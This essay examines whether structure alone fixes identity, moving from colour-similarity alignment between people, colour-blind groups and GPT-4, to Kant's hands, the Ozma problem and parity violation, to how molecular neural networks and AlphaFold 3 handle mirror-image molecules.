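The 51% rate understates the quality of the match, because many of the 93 colours have a near-duplicate in the set, and swapping two near-duplicates barely changes the fit. The top-five rate suggests that most of the errors were of this kind. It also means that few draws could have produced a match with red and green reversed. So if these people's judgments have a red-green symmetry, it is too rough to make the method mix up the two colours, though some of the asymmetry could come from the choice of 93 colours rather than from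 colour space.

Palmer needed the unique hues to rule out rotations of the colour circle, but real similarity judgments are also less symmetric under rotation than an idealised circle. In data on nine saturated hues, Xu and Kanan found that a rotation changes the table of people's similarity judgments by 0.26 of its overall size, compared with 0.003 for a standard computer model of hue. One reason may be that yellow is lighter than blue.

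The failure to match neurotypical and colour-blind groups doesn't seem to come from a symmetry. If a structure is symmetric, a wrong pairing fits as well as the right one, and both fit well. Here even the best pairing fitted poorly, and consistently worse than in comparisons within a group. Kawakita and colleagues point out that reddish and greenish colours lie close together in the colour-blind group's judgments and far apart in the other group's. In their simulations, the matching rate ranged from nearly perfect to chance even though the correlation between the two tables was always about 0.7.

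None of this work compares two individuals, which is what Locke asked about. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that this would require more than 4,000 judgments from each person, almost one for every pair of colours. In the University of Tokyo's press release *Is my red your red?* (2025), the senior researcher Masafumi Oizumi says that the study therefore could not reveal anything about individual differences, and promises a follow-up. Slides by his colleague Tsuchiya (2025) for a talk that October still listed a study of individuals among ongoing and future work. Pooling people's judgments matters because it would hide a few unusual people. On the estimate Nida-Rümelin cites, a group of 128 would most likely contain no pseudonormal people.

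Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgments may reflect what people know about colour words as well as how colours look. Research on children eases this concern somewhat. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that children aged 3 to 12 judge colour similarities in nearly the same way as adults, although their understanding and use of colour names change a great deal over those years.

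### GPT-4 and the LAB colour space

In the earlier paper *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) compared people with two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same 93 colours. The models received each colour as a hex code, the six-character code used on web pages, and rated the difference between two colours from 0 to 7. The researchers averaged the ratings over five runs. They also computed the colour differences in two standard colour spaces. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, and colour scientists designed LAB so that distances in it would approximate the differences people see.

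| Compared with neurotypical people | Correlation | Matching rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Chance | | 1.08% |

GPT-4's 91.4% is much higher than the 51% that two groups of neurotypical people reached with each other, but this doesn't mean GPT-4 resembles people more closely than they resemble each other. The 2024 comparison pooled all 426 participants, which gives about 30 judgments per pair of colours, whereas each group of 128 had only about two per pair. Fewer judgments make the tables noisier, which leads to more wrong matches.

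The hex codes were also labels that identified each colour to the models. Many web pages show hex codes next to colour names, so GPT-4 could have drawn on what people write about navy and turquoise. The researchers removed the labels only for the alignment. They say it is unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally in the way people do, since they could examine only its ratings. A version of GPT-4 that received coloured patches as images did slightly worse than the text version.

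LAB correlates with human judgments almost as well as GPT-4 does and better than GPT-3.5 does, yet almost none of its colours are matched correctly. Near-symmetries could be responsible.

The railway shows how that could happen. The rigid line has stations at 0, 2, 5 and 9 km, and a badly drawn card has dots at 0, 3.2, 6.2 and 9 cm. When the dots and stations are paired in the right order, the card's six distances have a high correlation with the line's, 0.91. But the squared differences between the two sets of distances add up to 5.76 for this pairing and only 2.56 for the reversed one, so the method chooses the reversed pairing. The line isn't exactly symmetric, but its gaps of 2, 3 and 4 km are close enough to symmetric that a modest distortion makes the wrong pairing fit better. The correlation can't detect this because it is computed only for the right pairing.

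For colours the evidence is indirect, and it points mildly against this explanation. Xu and Kanan looked for the relabelling that changes the table least while moving at least half of a set's colours a long way. For nine evenly spaced hues, the change is zero. For the 93-colour set it is 0.33, or about a third of the table's overall size, so they found no large-scale rearrangement that nearly preserves the table, though their search could have missed one. Swapping near-duplicates changes the table little, but this doesn't explain the result either. GPT-3.5's errors were roughly of this kind, with colours tending to match similar colours, but LAB's matches were not even close.

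However, the algorithm can still choose a rearrangement with a penalty of 0.33 if LAB's mismatch with human judgments is large enough, and Xu and Kanan did not align LAB with people. It would help to know whether the pairing the algorithm chose for LAB is a recognisable rotation or reflection of colour space, or a jumble. Alternatively, LAB may be distorted in a way that has little effect on the correlation. The formula Kawakita and colleagues used for LAB differences was developed for small colour differences, but most of the 4,371 pairs are far apart.

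The colour comparison used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No one seems to have published a repeat with language models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether 91.4% is typical of newer models. Researchers have since applied the method to other material, including people's and multimodal language models' responses to emotional videos in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025). Even within people, different kinds of judgment do not always match item by item. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, people's visual judgments of materials matched their verbal descriptions by broad category but not for individual items.

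### Whether the same structure means the same experience

*New Scientist* described the work on people as "the strongest evidence yet" that they share subjective experiences of colour. The philosopher Keith Allen disagrees in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. He takes the researchers' hypothesis to be that two people's experiences are identical if they have the same overall structure, and different if they don't. He objects that someone could see red and every other colour differently from other people while all the relations among the colours stayed the same. He adds that language models can produce colour similarities that match people's, but this doesn't mean they have conscious experiences of colour.

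Kawakita and colleagues largely agree in their 2025 paper. They say that a match is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and they use the same example of language models. They do conjecture that people whose structures fail to match must have different experiences, which is the other half of the hypothesis. An earlier abstract of the study, also called *Is my "red" your "red"?*, made the stronger claim that one neurotypical person's red "is indeed" another's, "from a structural perspective".

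Tsuchiya, one of the authors, goes further in his slides, where he writes that "If the relations are the same, the two are the same". He cites the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in category theory which implies that two objects with the same pattern of maps to every other object are isomorphic.

Applying the lemma to colour experiences raises a problem, because the lemma is about how two objects relate to the *same* other objects. By that test, Ashby and Denham, the two ends of the symmetric railway, are different stations, since Ashby is 2 km from Barton and Denham is 5 km from it. But this works only if we already know which station is Barton. Without names, Ashby and Denham are each a terminus 2 km from the nearest inner station. Comparing two people's experiences is like comparing stations without names, because nobody has yet matched any of one person's experiences with any of the other's.

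So Allen is right about what a match proves, and he disagrees more with the press coverage and Tsuchiya's slides than with the paper. The match is still evidence against every swap that would noticeably change the similarities, including most random ones. It can't rule out symmetric swaps or, as Cohen argued, experiences of a wholly different kind that have the same relations among them.

### Rotated colours and compass points

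An older experiment on language models used a few labels to deal with several possible readings. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether models trained only on text, four versions of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, could connect their colour and direction words to something outside ordinary language. Each prompt contained labelled examples, such as a colour's RGB code followed by its name, or a grid of zeros with a single 1 in it, followed by the word for the 1's position. The model then had to name a new case.

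A model might have memorised that the code (255, 0, 0) goes with "red", so the researchers also changed the worlds. They rotated all 367 colour codes about a fixed axis by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gave every name a new code but kept all the distances between colours. They rotated the compass by the same angles and swapped the meanings of words like "left" and "right". They also scrambled the names at random, which destroyed the relations.

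In the harder version of the task, the prompt left out some of the concepts altogether. For example, it might show north and east and then ask about south. These are the proportions of cases in which one of GPT-3's three most probable answers was right:

| Words | Original | Rotated or exchanged | Scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Eight compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
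| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the original one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this would be very hard to explain if the model were using a look-up table. The GPT-2 models did much worse. On colours, the largest scored 19%, 18% and 16% in the three conditions.

The colour result is weaker than it looks because an answer counted as right if it contained part of the correct name, so "red" was accepted for "deep tuscan red". In Patel and Pavlick's illustration, the prompt contains the primary and secondary colours plus shades of red, and the test colour is navy blue. A model could get this right by finding the nearest labelled colour in the prompt and answering "blue". This method would work equally well after a rotation and badly after scrambling, even if the model knew nothing about how colour words relate to one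 another. Scores were lower when exact matches were required, but Patel and Pavlick say the trends were the same.

The compass words are better evidence because researchers can leave "south" out of the labelled examples. The model's word knowledge fits the original compass and the rotated ones equally well, and the examples in the prompt determine which one applies. Patel and Pavlick compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone points you north, you also know where south is, and if they wrongly point east and call it north, you will infer that west is south.

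One label is enough to work out every direction on a turned compass if you know that east comes clockwise after north, because turning keeps the clockwise order. On a mirrored compass, where west comes clockwise after north, you can still find south from a label for north, but you would swap east and west. Adding a label for south would not help. You need a label for a direction off the north-south line to detect the mirroring.

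## Left and right hands, and how to tell a distant listener which is which

On a compass, one well-placed label is enough to rule out the mirror image. The same ambiguity exists in three dimensions, and the classic example is a pair of hands. Immanuel Kant used it in 1768 to argue about the nature of space. In 1964 the science writer Martin Gardner turned it into a puzzle about how to tell which hand is which when nobody can supply the label.

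Apart from details such as scars and rings, a person's two hands have the same shape and size. Every distance between two points on the left hand equals the distance between the corresponding points on the right, and the angles match too. Yet "the surface which encloses the one cannot possibly enclose the other", as Kant put it, so a left hand won't go into a right-hand glove. In *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There*, Huggett (2024) imagines building a hand from a list of all the distances between its bones. You could build a left hand or a right hand, and you couldn't work out from the list which was correct.

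The list leaves out the sign of a determinant, which differs between right and left hands. Suppose three arrows start from the middle of a hand and meet at right angles, running 6 cm along the thumb, 10 cm along the fingers and 1 cm straight out of the palm. If you hold up your right hand with its back towards you, and measure along axes that run to your right, upwards and towards you, the arrows are (−6, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, −1). Their determinant is (−6) × 10 × (−1) = 60. On a left hand in the same position the thumb points the other way, so the determinant is −60.

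The lengths of the arrows and the angles between them fix the square of the determinant, 3,600, but not its sign. The sign alone doesn't identify a hand, because it also depends on the handedness of the axes. Someone whose first axis runs to the left gets −60 for the right hand.

### Kant's lone hand

Kant was arguing against relationalism, the view that space is nothing more than the spatial relations among bodies. The relations among a hand's parts don't make it left or right, so a relationalist has to look at its relations to other bodies. Kant asked his readers to imagine that the first thing ever created was a human hand, with nothing to compare it with. He thought it would still have to be either left or right, because otherwise it would fit equally well on either side of a human body, which he considered impossible. He concluded that a hand is left or right because of its relation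 to absolute space, which exists independently of any bodies.

Severo (2011) notes in *Three Remarks on the Interpretation of Kant on Incongruent Counterparts* that Kant gave up this conclusion soon afterwards. Many later philosophers have criticised the argument, but it still has defenders. *The Asymmetry of Space* (2016) proposes that Kant had in mind a space with forces in it, an idea he had accepted since the 1750s, and that critics have overlooked this.

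Relationalists reply that a lone hand is neither left nor right. Huggett calls the positive part of this reply the fitting account. Imagine a universe containing only hands of one shape and size. Two hands are congruent if one could be moved exactly into the other's place without squashing or stretching. Congruence sorts the hands into two classes, and calling one of them "left" is only a convention. A glove has the same handedness as the hands that fit it. For some objects, the choice of what counts as fitting is arbitrary. A right-handed screw moves in the direction of your right thumb when you turn it the way that hand's fingers curl, but people could have adopted the opposite rule.

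On this account a lone hand has the same handedness as itself and the opposite handedness to nothing, so the question of whether it is left or right doesn't arise. Kant objected that it must fit one side of a body and not the other. Huggett agrees that if a perfectly symmetrical body enters the lone hand's universe, the hand will match one of the body's hands and not the other. Kant would ask whether it matches the left one or the right one, but this assumes that the body's hands already differ in that way, which the relationalist denies.

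A body with a ring on one hand is a harder case, because the lone hand might match the ringed hand or the bare one, and nothing about the lone hand determines which. Huggett answers that how two things are related can be a further fact, beyond the facts about each one. Distance is an example. Nothing about the hand and the body, taken separately, determines how far apart they will be, and nobody concludes that the hand has a hidden property of being far away.

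This seems right to me only if absolute space does no better, and Huggett argues that it doesn't.

Suppose each region of space has its own identity, so that a hand could either fill a given hand-shaped region or be the region's mirror image. The body with the ring could still be placed in two ways, with either its ringed hand or its bare hand matching the lone hand.

Whether hands come in two kinds also depends on the space around them. Sliding a cut-out letter F around a table never makes it match its mirror image, but turning it over does. In four-dimensional space, you could make a left hand match a right one in the same way.

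### Pointing

Parents teach a child which hand is left by touching it and saying "left". The child can then apply the label to any other hand congruent to that one. This works only with a handed object, meaning one that can't be rotated to match its mirror image, so pointing at a ball would not help. Pointing sideways works if both people already agree on which way is up and which way is forward.

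Dasgupta (2020), in *How to Be a Relationalist*, describes an alternative to the view that "left" means "like the hand that someone pointed at". In the example, people can say only whether two hands are congruent. They introduce two marks, # and \*, with the rule that hands with the same mark are congruent and hands with different marks are not. They can give the first hand either mark, but after that they have no choice, because a wrong mark would imply something false about congruence.

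Such a community might keep a standard glove in a public place to help everyone use # consistently. But if they found that an illusion had misled them and the glove didn't match the other things they called #, they would re-mark the glove and keep using # as before. Dasgupta thinks "left" and "right" work the same way. If so, people learn the words through pointing, but the whole community's usage anchors their meaning. Either way, a newcomer needs to encounter a handed object that others have already labelled.

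### The Ozma problem

In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake used a radio telescope to listen for signals from other civilisations, and named the search Project Ozma after a princess in the Oz books. Gardner borrowed the name for a puzzle. Suppose we can communicate with a distant civilisation by radio pulses. Can we explain what we mean by "left" if there is no handed object that both sides can observe?

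We can tell a distant listener that "down" is the way things fall and "forward" is the way he is looking, but ordinary descriptions don't tell him which of the two remaining directions is left. Suppose we send a picture as 35 pulses, to be laid out in seven rows of five. If he starts each row on the side we call the right, he will get the mirror image of our picture. We could tell him to start on the left, but that is the word we are trying to explain. Describing the handed molecules in our bodies fails too, because his body might use their mirror images.

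Gardner's condition excludes some easy solutions. If both sides could see the same lopsided group of stars, we could describe it and say which star was on the left. We could also send a radio wave whose electric field rotates as it travels, because the field traces a corkscrew that the listener could examine directly.

Without a shared object, we need an experiment that the listener can do and in which a result and its mirror image are not equally likely. Until the mid-1950s most physicists thought there was no such experiment, because they believed that the laws of nature conserve parity, which means that the mirror image of any possible process is equally likely. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this for the weak interaction, the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay.

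### Cobalt-60

Chien-Shiung Wu tested it that winter with a low-temperature group at the US National Bureau of Standards. They used cobalt-60, whose spinning nuclei emit electrons when they decay. At ordinary temperatures the spin axes point in all directions. Wu's team cooled the cobalt to within about a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins. They then counted the electrons coming out in one direction, reversed the field, and counted again.

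A nucleus is like a smooth ball spinning on a vertical axis above a mirror on the floor. Its reflection spins the same way round, but when an electron leaves upwards, the reflected electron leaves downwards. If mirrored processes are equally likely, electrons must leave upwards and downwards equally often. Wu's team found that more electrons left in one direction along the axis, and that the preference switched when the field was reversed and faded as the cobalt warmed up. A direction along an axis and a direction of turning around it together define a left-handed or right-handed screw, so the cobalt decays favour one kind of screw.

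We can now tell the listener to make cobalt-60, which we can identify by its 27 protons and 33 neutrons, and cool it inside a current-carrying coil of wire whose axis is horizontal. More of the decay electrons will come out of one end of the coil than the other. He should stand facing that end and work out which way the electrons in the wire are moving at the top of the coil. They are moving towards what we call his left.

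The listener doesn't need to see our cobalt or anything else of ours. The method relies on his cobalt obeying the same law as ours.

### If the listener is made of antimatter

Every kind of particle has an antiparticle with the same mass and the opposite charge. The electron's antiparticle is the positron. A listener made of antimatter would have positrons in his atoms, and his radio signals would not reveal this. He would call his positrons "electrons", because we would have told him that electrons are the light particles in the outer parts of atoms.

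If the laws for antimatter are the mirror image of the laws for matter, our instructions would mislead him. Three things would be different in his experiment:

- The positrons in his wire would produce the opposite magnetic field from electrons going round the same way.
- A given field would line up the spins of his nuclei in the opposite direction.
- His nuclei would favour emission along the direction of their spin, whereas ours favour emission against it.

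Because two reversals cancel out, three have the same effect as one. When he faced the end with more emissions, the particles at the top of his coil would move to what we call his right, and he would label his hands the wrong way round.

In physics, C is the operation that replaces every particle with its antiparticle, P is mirror reflection, and CP is both together. After Wu's experiment, it seemed that CP might be an exact symmetry even though P was not. In that case, left-handed matter processes and right-handed antimatter processes would be like the two ends of the symmetric railway. We could tell the listener how handedness depends on the type of matter, but not whether he was made of matter or antimatter.

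CP violation is any difference between the rate of a process and the rate of its CP counterpart. James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found it in 1964 in the decays of neutral kaons, particles that come in a shorter-lived and a longer-lived form. If CP symmetry were exact, the longer-lived form could never decay into two pions (lighter particles), but about two in every thousand of the decays they recorded produced two pions.

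A few years later, physicists measured a related effect that is more useful for our message. Longer-lived neutral kaons often decay into a pion, a neutrino or antineutrino, and either an electron or a positron. They produce about 1,007 positrons for every 1,000 electrons. We can ask the listener whether the particle produced slightly more often is the kind found in his own atoms. In our world it is not, so if he says that it is, he is made of antimatter, and we tell him to swap the labels he got from the cobalt.

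Standard theory implies that the laws of physics stay the same if we swap matter and antimatter (C), reflect space (P) and reverse the direction of time, and no experiment has found a violation. But this symmetry can't confuse a listener who is exchanging messages with us, because we both agree on whether a question comes before its answer.

### A law that distinguishes left from right

Cobalt also seems to cause trouble for the relationalist. John Earman argued that if left-handed and right-handed things behave differently, there must be some real difference between them, and that a relationalist can't state the law describing how their behaviour differs. Dasgupta explains the problem with an example from the philosopher Oliver Pooley. Suppose matter consists of tiny hand-shaped particles called handrons, and a handron changes colour in a collision if and only if it is left-handed. What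 can this law mean if there is no such property as being left-handed?

Pooley's answer is a law stated only in terms of congruence. If two handrons are congruent, either both change colour when they collide with something or neither does. If they are incongruent, exactly one of them does. This law agrees with everything that anyone could observe about handrons, but in a universe with just two congruent handrons about to collide, it doesn't determine whether both will change colour or neither will. It also makes what one handron does now depend on what other handrons do, possibly thousands of miles away. *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space* (Pooley 2001) defends the relational account against Kant and concludes that it can handle laws that violate parity, but only by accepting this non-locality.

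The alternative is to add an orientation to space, which is in effect a tiny standard hand at every point, with no sudden switches between left and right hands at neighbouring points. Each cobalt nucleus could then respond to the standard hand at its own location. *Reflections on parity nonconservation* argues that Kant's geometrical argument fails but that laws like the one for cobalt do require an orientation. *Kant's hands and Earman's pions* reaches the opposite conclusion, that believers in a real space have no advantage over the relationalist.

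Dasgupta accepts that the relational law is incomplete and non-local but thinks this counts in its favour. Nobody has observed a handron lining up with an orientation. If every handron and every observer were mirrored while the orientation stayed the same, everything would look the same, though the handrons that change colour would now be the ones that don't line up with the orientation. People have observed that all the handrons that change colour are congruent with one another. A physicist who knows this can predict the next collision with certainty, and the gap in the law appears only when one considers the universe as a whole.

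An orientation offers an explanation of why cobalt in distant places behaves alike, while the relational law only states that it does. Dasgupta replies that the evidence would support at most the claim that colour-changing handrons either all agree with an orientation or all disagree with it. That claim is as incomplete as the relational law. The Ozma message doesn't help decide the matter, because it relies only on the listener's cobalt behaving like ours, which both sides accept.

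### Whether a mirrored universe would be a different one

If someone mirrored the entire universe, including every cobalt decay, nobody inside would notice. One might infer that "the mirrored universe" is just another description of this one.

Ismael and van Fraassen (2009), in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, explain when such an inference is reasonable. A theory has superfluous structure if it represents one physical situation in several ways. They look for transformations that never turn a universe that obeys the laws into one that breaks them, or the reverse, and that leave everything people could perceive unchanged.

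Neither condition is enough alone. In one toy theory, there are exactly three objects, and either all are black triangles or all are orange squares. Swapping black triangles for orange squares respects the theory's laws, but anyone could see the difference. Conversely, a spinning empty bucket can look just like a still one, but in Newton's physics water would climb the sides of only the spinning one. So Ismael and van Fraassen dismiss a distinction only if it would have no perceptible effects in any circumstances that the laws allow.

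The test's result for the mirrored universe depends on how one states the law for cobalt. If the law is that cobalt nuclei agree with an orientation of space, mirroring the nuclei but not the orientation produces a universe that breaks the law, although nobody in it could tell. The first condition fails, so the test doesn't justify treating the two universes as one. If the law is only that all cobalt nuclei favour the same kind of screw, the mirrored universe obeys it and meets both conditions. The test therefore can't settle the dispute over the orientation, because each side states the law differently. Ismael and van Fraassen say that logic alone doesn't determine what is superfluous, and that metaphysical views and a preference for observable content also play a part.

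In Newton's theory, adding the same constant velocity to everything in the universe makes no observable difference, so many philosophers conclude that absolute velocity isn't real. Møller-Nielsen (2016), in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation*, argues that this symmetry only gives us a reason to look for a theory without absolute velocity. He thinks we can draw the conclusion only once we have a clear account of what the universes with and without the added velocity have in common. Physicists can supply one here by describing space and time in a way that keeps absolute acceleration and drops absolute velocity. Other philosophers reply that the inference can be justified before we have such an account.

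The demand is easy to meet for hands in a space without an orientation. A universe and its mirror image have the same distances and the same facts about which hands are congruent, and the relationalist says there are no other facts. Møller-Nielsen considers such cases unproblematic because the two descriptions are isomorphic and differ at most in which individual things or places play which roles. If the space has an orientation that stays fixed while the matter is mirrored, the descriptions aren't isomorphic, since cobalt matches the orientation in one but not in the other. His view then requires a theory without the orientation. Pooley's law is a candidate, so whether the two universes are really one depends partly on whether the law's non-locality is acceptable.

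Someone who keeps the orientation has to accept that nobody can know whether our cobalt agrees with it. It is hard even to say what we don't know. If we name the orientation "the one that our cobalt agrees with", then our cobalt agrees with it by definition. David Lewis noticed a similar difficulty about knowing which property plays which causal role. Dasgupta has argued that such ignorance is inexpressible and consists in failing to identify something by its nature or essence.

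The distant listener's ignorance is different. He has hands of his own and can name them, so he can ask whether our left hands are like the ones he calls, say, "ploo". His hands and ours are in the same space, and a glove from Earth would fit one of his hands and not the other. His question therefore had a right answer before anyone did the cobalt experiment.

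## Neural networks and mirror images: molecules and photographs

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called enantiomers. Like Kant's hands, they cannot be turned to match each other. The two forms have the same boiling point and dissolve equally well in most solvents, but a protein may bind one and not the other. A program that predicts how drugs behave therefore needs to tell them apart, but several well-known neural networks cannot.

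Suppose four atoms are at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, √5, √10 and √13. Moving the last atom to (0, 0, −3) produces the mirror image and leaves all six distances the same. But the signed volume of the tetrahedron, which is one sixth of the determinant of the vectors from the first atom to the other three, changes from +1 to −1.

The symmetric railway was ambiguous because its stations could be swapped without changing its structure. These atoms can't be swapped, since all six distances between them are different. The structure is rigid, so anyone matching it by distances would identify every atom correctly. Even then, the distances fit both the molecule's shape and its mirror image, because reflection preserves distances.

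### Networks that compute from distances

SchNet, a network that predicts the properties of molecules, takes as input the types of atoms and the distances between them. Both are the same for a pair of enantiomers, so SchNet must give the same output for each, regardless of training. DimeNet also uses the angles between the lines joining atoms, but the distances determine those angles, so reflection doesn't change them either.

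Other networks attach arrows as well as numbers to each atom. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors for Hetero-Chiral Protein-Peptide Interaction Design*, prove that a common design of this kind has the same limitation. They reflect a molecule through its centre, which reverses every arrow and changes handedness as a mirror does. Every layer of the network then produces the same numbers as before and the same arrows reversed. If the final description uses only the numbers and the lengths of the arrows, it is the same for both forms.

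Their remedy is to add arrows that don't reverse. The cross product of two arrows is a third arrow at right angles to both, and it stays the same if both arrows reverse because the two minus signs cancel. In the four-atom example, the arrows to the second and third atoms have the cross product (0, 0, 2). The sum of this cross product and the arrow to the fourth atom is (0, 0, 5), with length 5. For the mirror image, the sum is (0, 0, −1), with length 1, so the length now depends on handedness.

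Some sums don't distinguish the two forms. For example, the cross product plus the arrow to the second atom is (1, 0, 2) in both. Yang and colleagues prove only that most ways of mixing the two kinds of arrow separate a molecule from its mirror image.

### Telling the two forms apart

Torsion angles also change sign in a mirror. For four atoms in a chain, viewed along the middle bond, the torsion angle is how far clockwise the nearest atom must turn to line up with the farthest. The chain (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) has a torsion angle of −90°, a quarter turn anticlockwise, and its mirror image has one of 90°.

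But molecules constantly twist around their bonds, which changes the torsion angles without changing the handedness. *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (Adams, Pattanaik and Coley, 2021) introduces ChIRo, a network designed to be unaffected by this twisting. It represents each torsion angle around a bond as an arrow pointing at that angle, adds the arrows, and keeps only the length of the sum. Twisting the bond turns all the arrows by the same amount, so the length stays the same.

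This also discards the handedness. For example, two arrows of length 1 at 0° and 120° have a sum of length 1. In the mirror image they are at 0° and −120°, and the sum again has length 1. So ChIRo first turns each arrow by a fixed amount that it learns in training and that depends on the atoms involved. If the second arrow is turned an extra 60°, the arrows in one form are at 0° and 180° and cancel out. In the other form they are at 0° and −60°, and their sum has length 1.73.

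Adams and colleagues trained ChIRo and three other networks to label molecules as R or S, chemists' names for the two possible arrangements around a carbon atom with four different neighbours. They used 466,000 three-dimensional snapshots of 78,000 molecules and kept 15% of the data for testing. They also trained some of the networks, those that use torsion angles, to predict which way a molecule rotates polarised light. That direction can't be worked out from the R or S label.

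| Network | What it computes from | R or S | Rotation of light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SchNet | Distances | 54.5% | |
| DimeNet++ | Distances and angles | 65.7% | |
| SphereNet | Distances, angles and torsions | 98.2% | 65.5% |
| ChIRo | The same, with torsions grouped by bond | 98.5% | 79.3% |

If every molecule had come with its exact mirror image, SchNet and DimeNet++ would have scored 50%, because they would have got one member of each pair right and the other wrong. They probably did better because the stored snapshots of the two forms were twisted differently. In another experiment, DimeNet++ seemed to separate the two forms of a molecule, but the separation disappeared when the researchers reflected the snapshots.

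SphereNet's results on polarised light are more worrying, because it has access to each molecule's handedness. When Adams and colleagues trained it on only one snapshot of each molecule, its accuracy fell to 55.2%, while ChIRo's stayed at 79.1%. They suggest that SphereNet confuses a twist in a molecule with a change of handedness.

### Designing mirror-image peptides

Living things build their proteins almost entirely from the L form of amino acids, whose mirror image is called the D form. Enzymes that break down proteins don't recognise peptides (short chains of amino acids) made from the D form, so drugs made from these peptides could last longer in the body.

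Hardly any known structures show a D-peptide attached to a natural protein, so Yang and colleagues had only L examples to train on. Their program, PepMirror, therefore reflects the target protein, designs an L-peptide to fit the reflected target, and then reflects both back. The two still fit together, and the peptide is now made of D amino acids.

The method fails if the network treats reflections alike. Reflecting the target then only reflects the peptide that the network would have produced anyway, and reflecting back undoes this. These are the percentages of amino acids with the required handedness:

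| Program | L-peptide wanted | D-peptide wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PepGLAD | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| PocketXMol | 57.8% | 43.1% |
| UniMoMo | 77.0% | 23.9% |
| PepMirror | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The first three rows each add up to about 100%, as they should if the only effect of reflecting the target is to reflect the peptide. PepMirror is UniMoMo with the cross products added, so comparing the two is a fair test of adding them.

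The laboratory test was less clear. Yang and colleagues had 12 of PepMirror's D-peptides made, and one of them bound to the intended protein, CD38, a drug target in multiple myeloma. But its mirror image, made of L amino acids, bound about equally well. They repeated the measurement and confirmed that the two peptides had opposite handedness. PepMirror got the handedness right, but handedness apparently made little difference to whether this peptide bound.

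### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shape of a protein and the molecules attached to it. Its design does not force it to treat mirror images alike. It works directly on atomic coordinates, and its input includes a reference structure of each component with the correct handedness.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with small molecules (ligands) attached. They generated 25 predictions for each and chose the one with the best score, after dividing the score by 100 if the ligand had the wrong handedness or collided with the protein. Even so, the rate of handedness errors was 4.4%. With such a heavy penalty, a prediction with the wrong handedness should be chosen only when practically all 25 were faulty,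 so these errors were probably not due to chance in sampling.

In one of the errors, AlphaFold 3 reversed the arrangement around a carbon atom in a sugar acid ligand. Sugars have many carbons where this can happen. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* points out that Abramson and colleagues didn't break the errors down by kind of ligand, so the error rate for some kinds could be much higher than the overall rate.

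AlphaFold 3 does much worse on D-peptides. *Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?* reports 3,255 experiments on D-peptides bound to natural L-proteins. The input explicitly specified the D form, but the predicted handedness was wrong 51% of the time, about as often as if it had been chosen at random for each amino acid. Generating more predictions didn't help. AlphaFold 3 also often placed the peptide in the protein the wrong way round, and its confidence scores didn't separate good predictions from bad ones.

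*HighRes_Builder*, which covers amino acids outside the standard set, gives a handedness accuracy of about 64% and reports that AlphaFold 3 consistently turns D amino acids into L ones. This doesn't quite agree with the 51% error rate in the D-peptide experiments, because a program that always built the L form would be wrong about D-peptides nearly 100% of the time. The preference for L may depend on the peptide or on how the researchers enter it.

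### Why it goes wrong without a symmetry

A D-peptide and an L-peptide in the same position on an L-protein have different distances to the protein's atoms. Only reflecting the whole complex would preserve all the distances. Likewise, inverting one chiral carbon in a sugar that has several changes some distances, because the result isn't the sugar's mirror image. So even a network that computed only from distances could in principle have avoided these errors.

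The training data are a more likely cause. In a database of natural proteins, the L form is almost always correct, so a network can do very well in training while barely using the reference structure. Abramson and colleagues also dropped the penalties for impossible chemistry that they had used in training AlphaFold 2, because the new method usually learned the local geometry without them.

Handedness errors also have little effect on the usual measure of accuracy. Abramson and colleagues count a ligand as correct if the root-mean-square error in its atoms' positions is below 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Swapping two single-atom groups on a carbon moves each by about 2.4 ångströms. If the other 28 atoms of a 30-atom ligand are in the right place, the error is only about 0.6 ångströms, so the prediction counts as correct even though it shows a different molecule.

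Some of AlphaFold 3's mistakes have nothing to do with mirror images. Goddard and Croll (2026) found that it predicts cyclohexane, a puckered ring of six carbon atoms, as a flat ring like benzene, which has fewer hydrogen atoms. By their account, errors of this sort affect more than half of ligands. This suggests that handedness is one of several chemical details in the input that AlphaFold 3 doesn't reliably follow.

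Other programs of the same kind have similar trouble. *PoseX* (2025) includes a case study of two complexes in which AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 made handedness errors but Boltz-1x did not. According to RosettaCommons' *RF3 Documentation*, adding information about handedness during training improved RosettaFold-3's predictions for handed ligands. That makes sense if, without it, training didn't do enough to make the network use handedness.

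### Flipped photographs

A photograph and its flipped copy are different inputs to a network that processes pixels. It is less obvious whether anything shows which one is the original.

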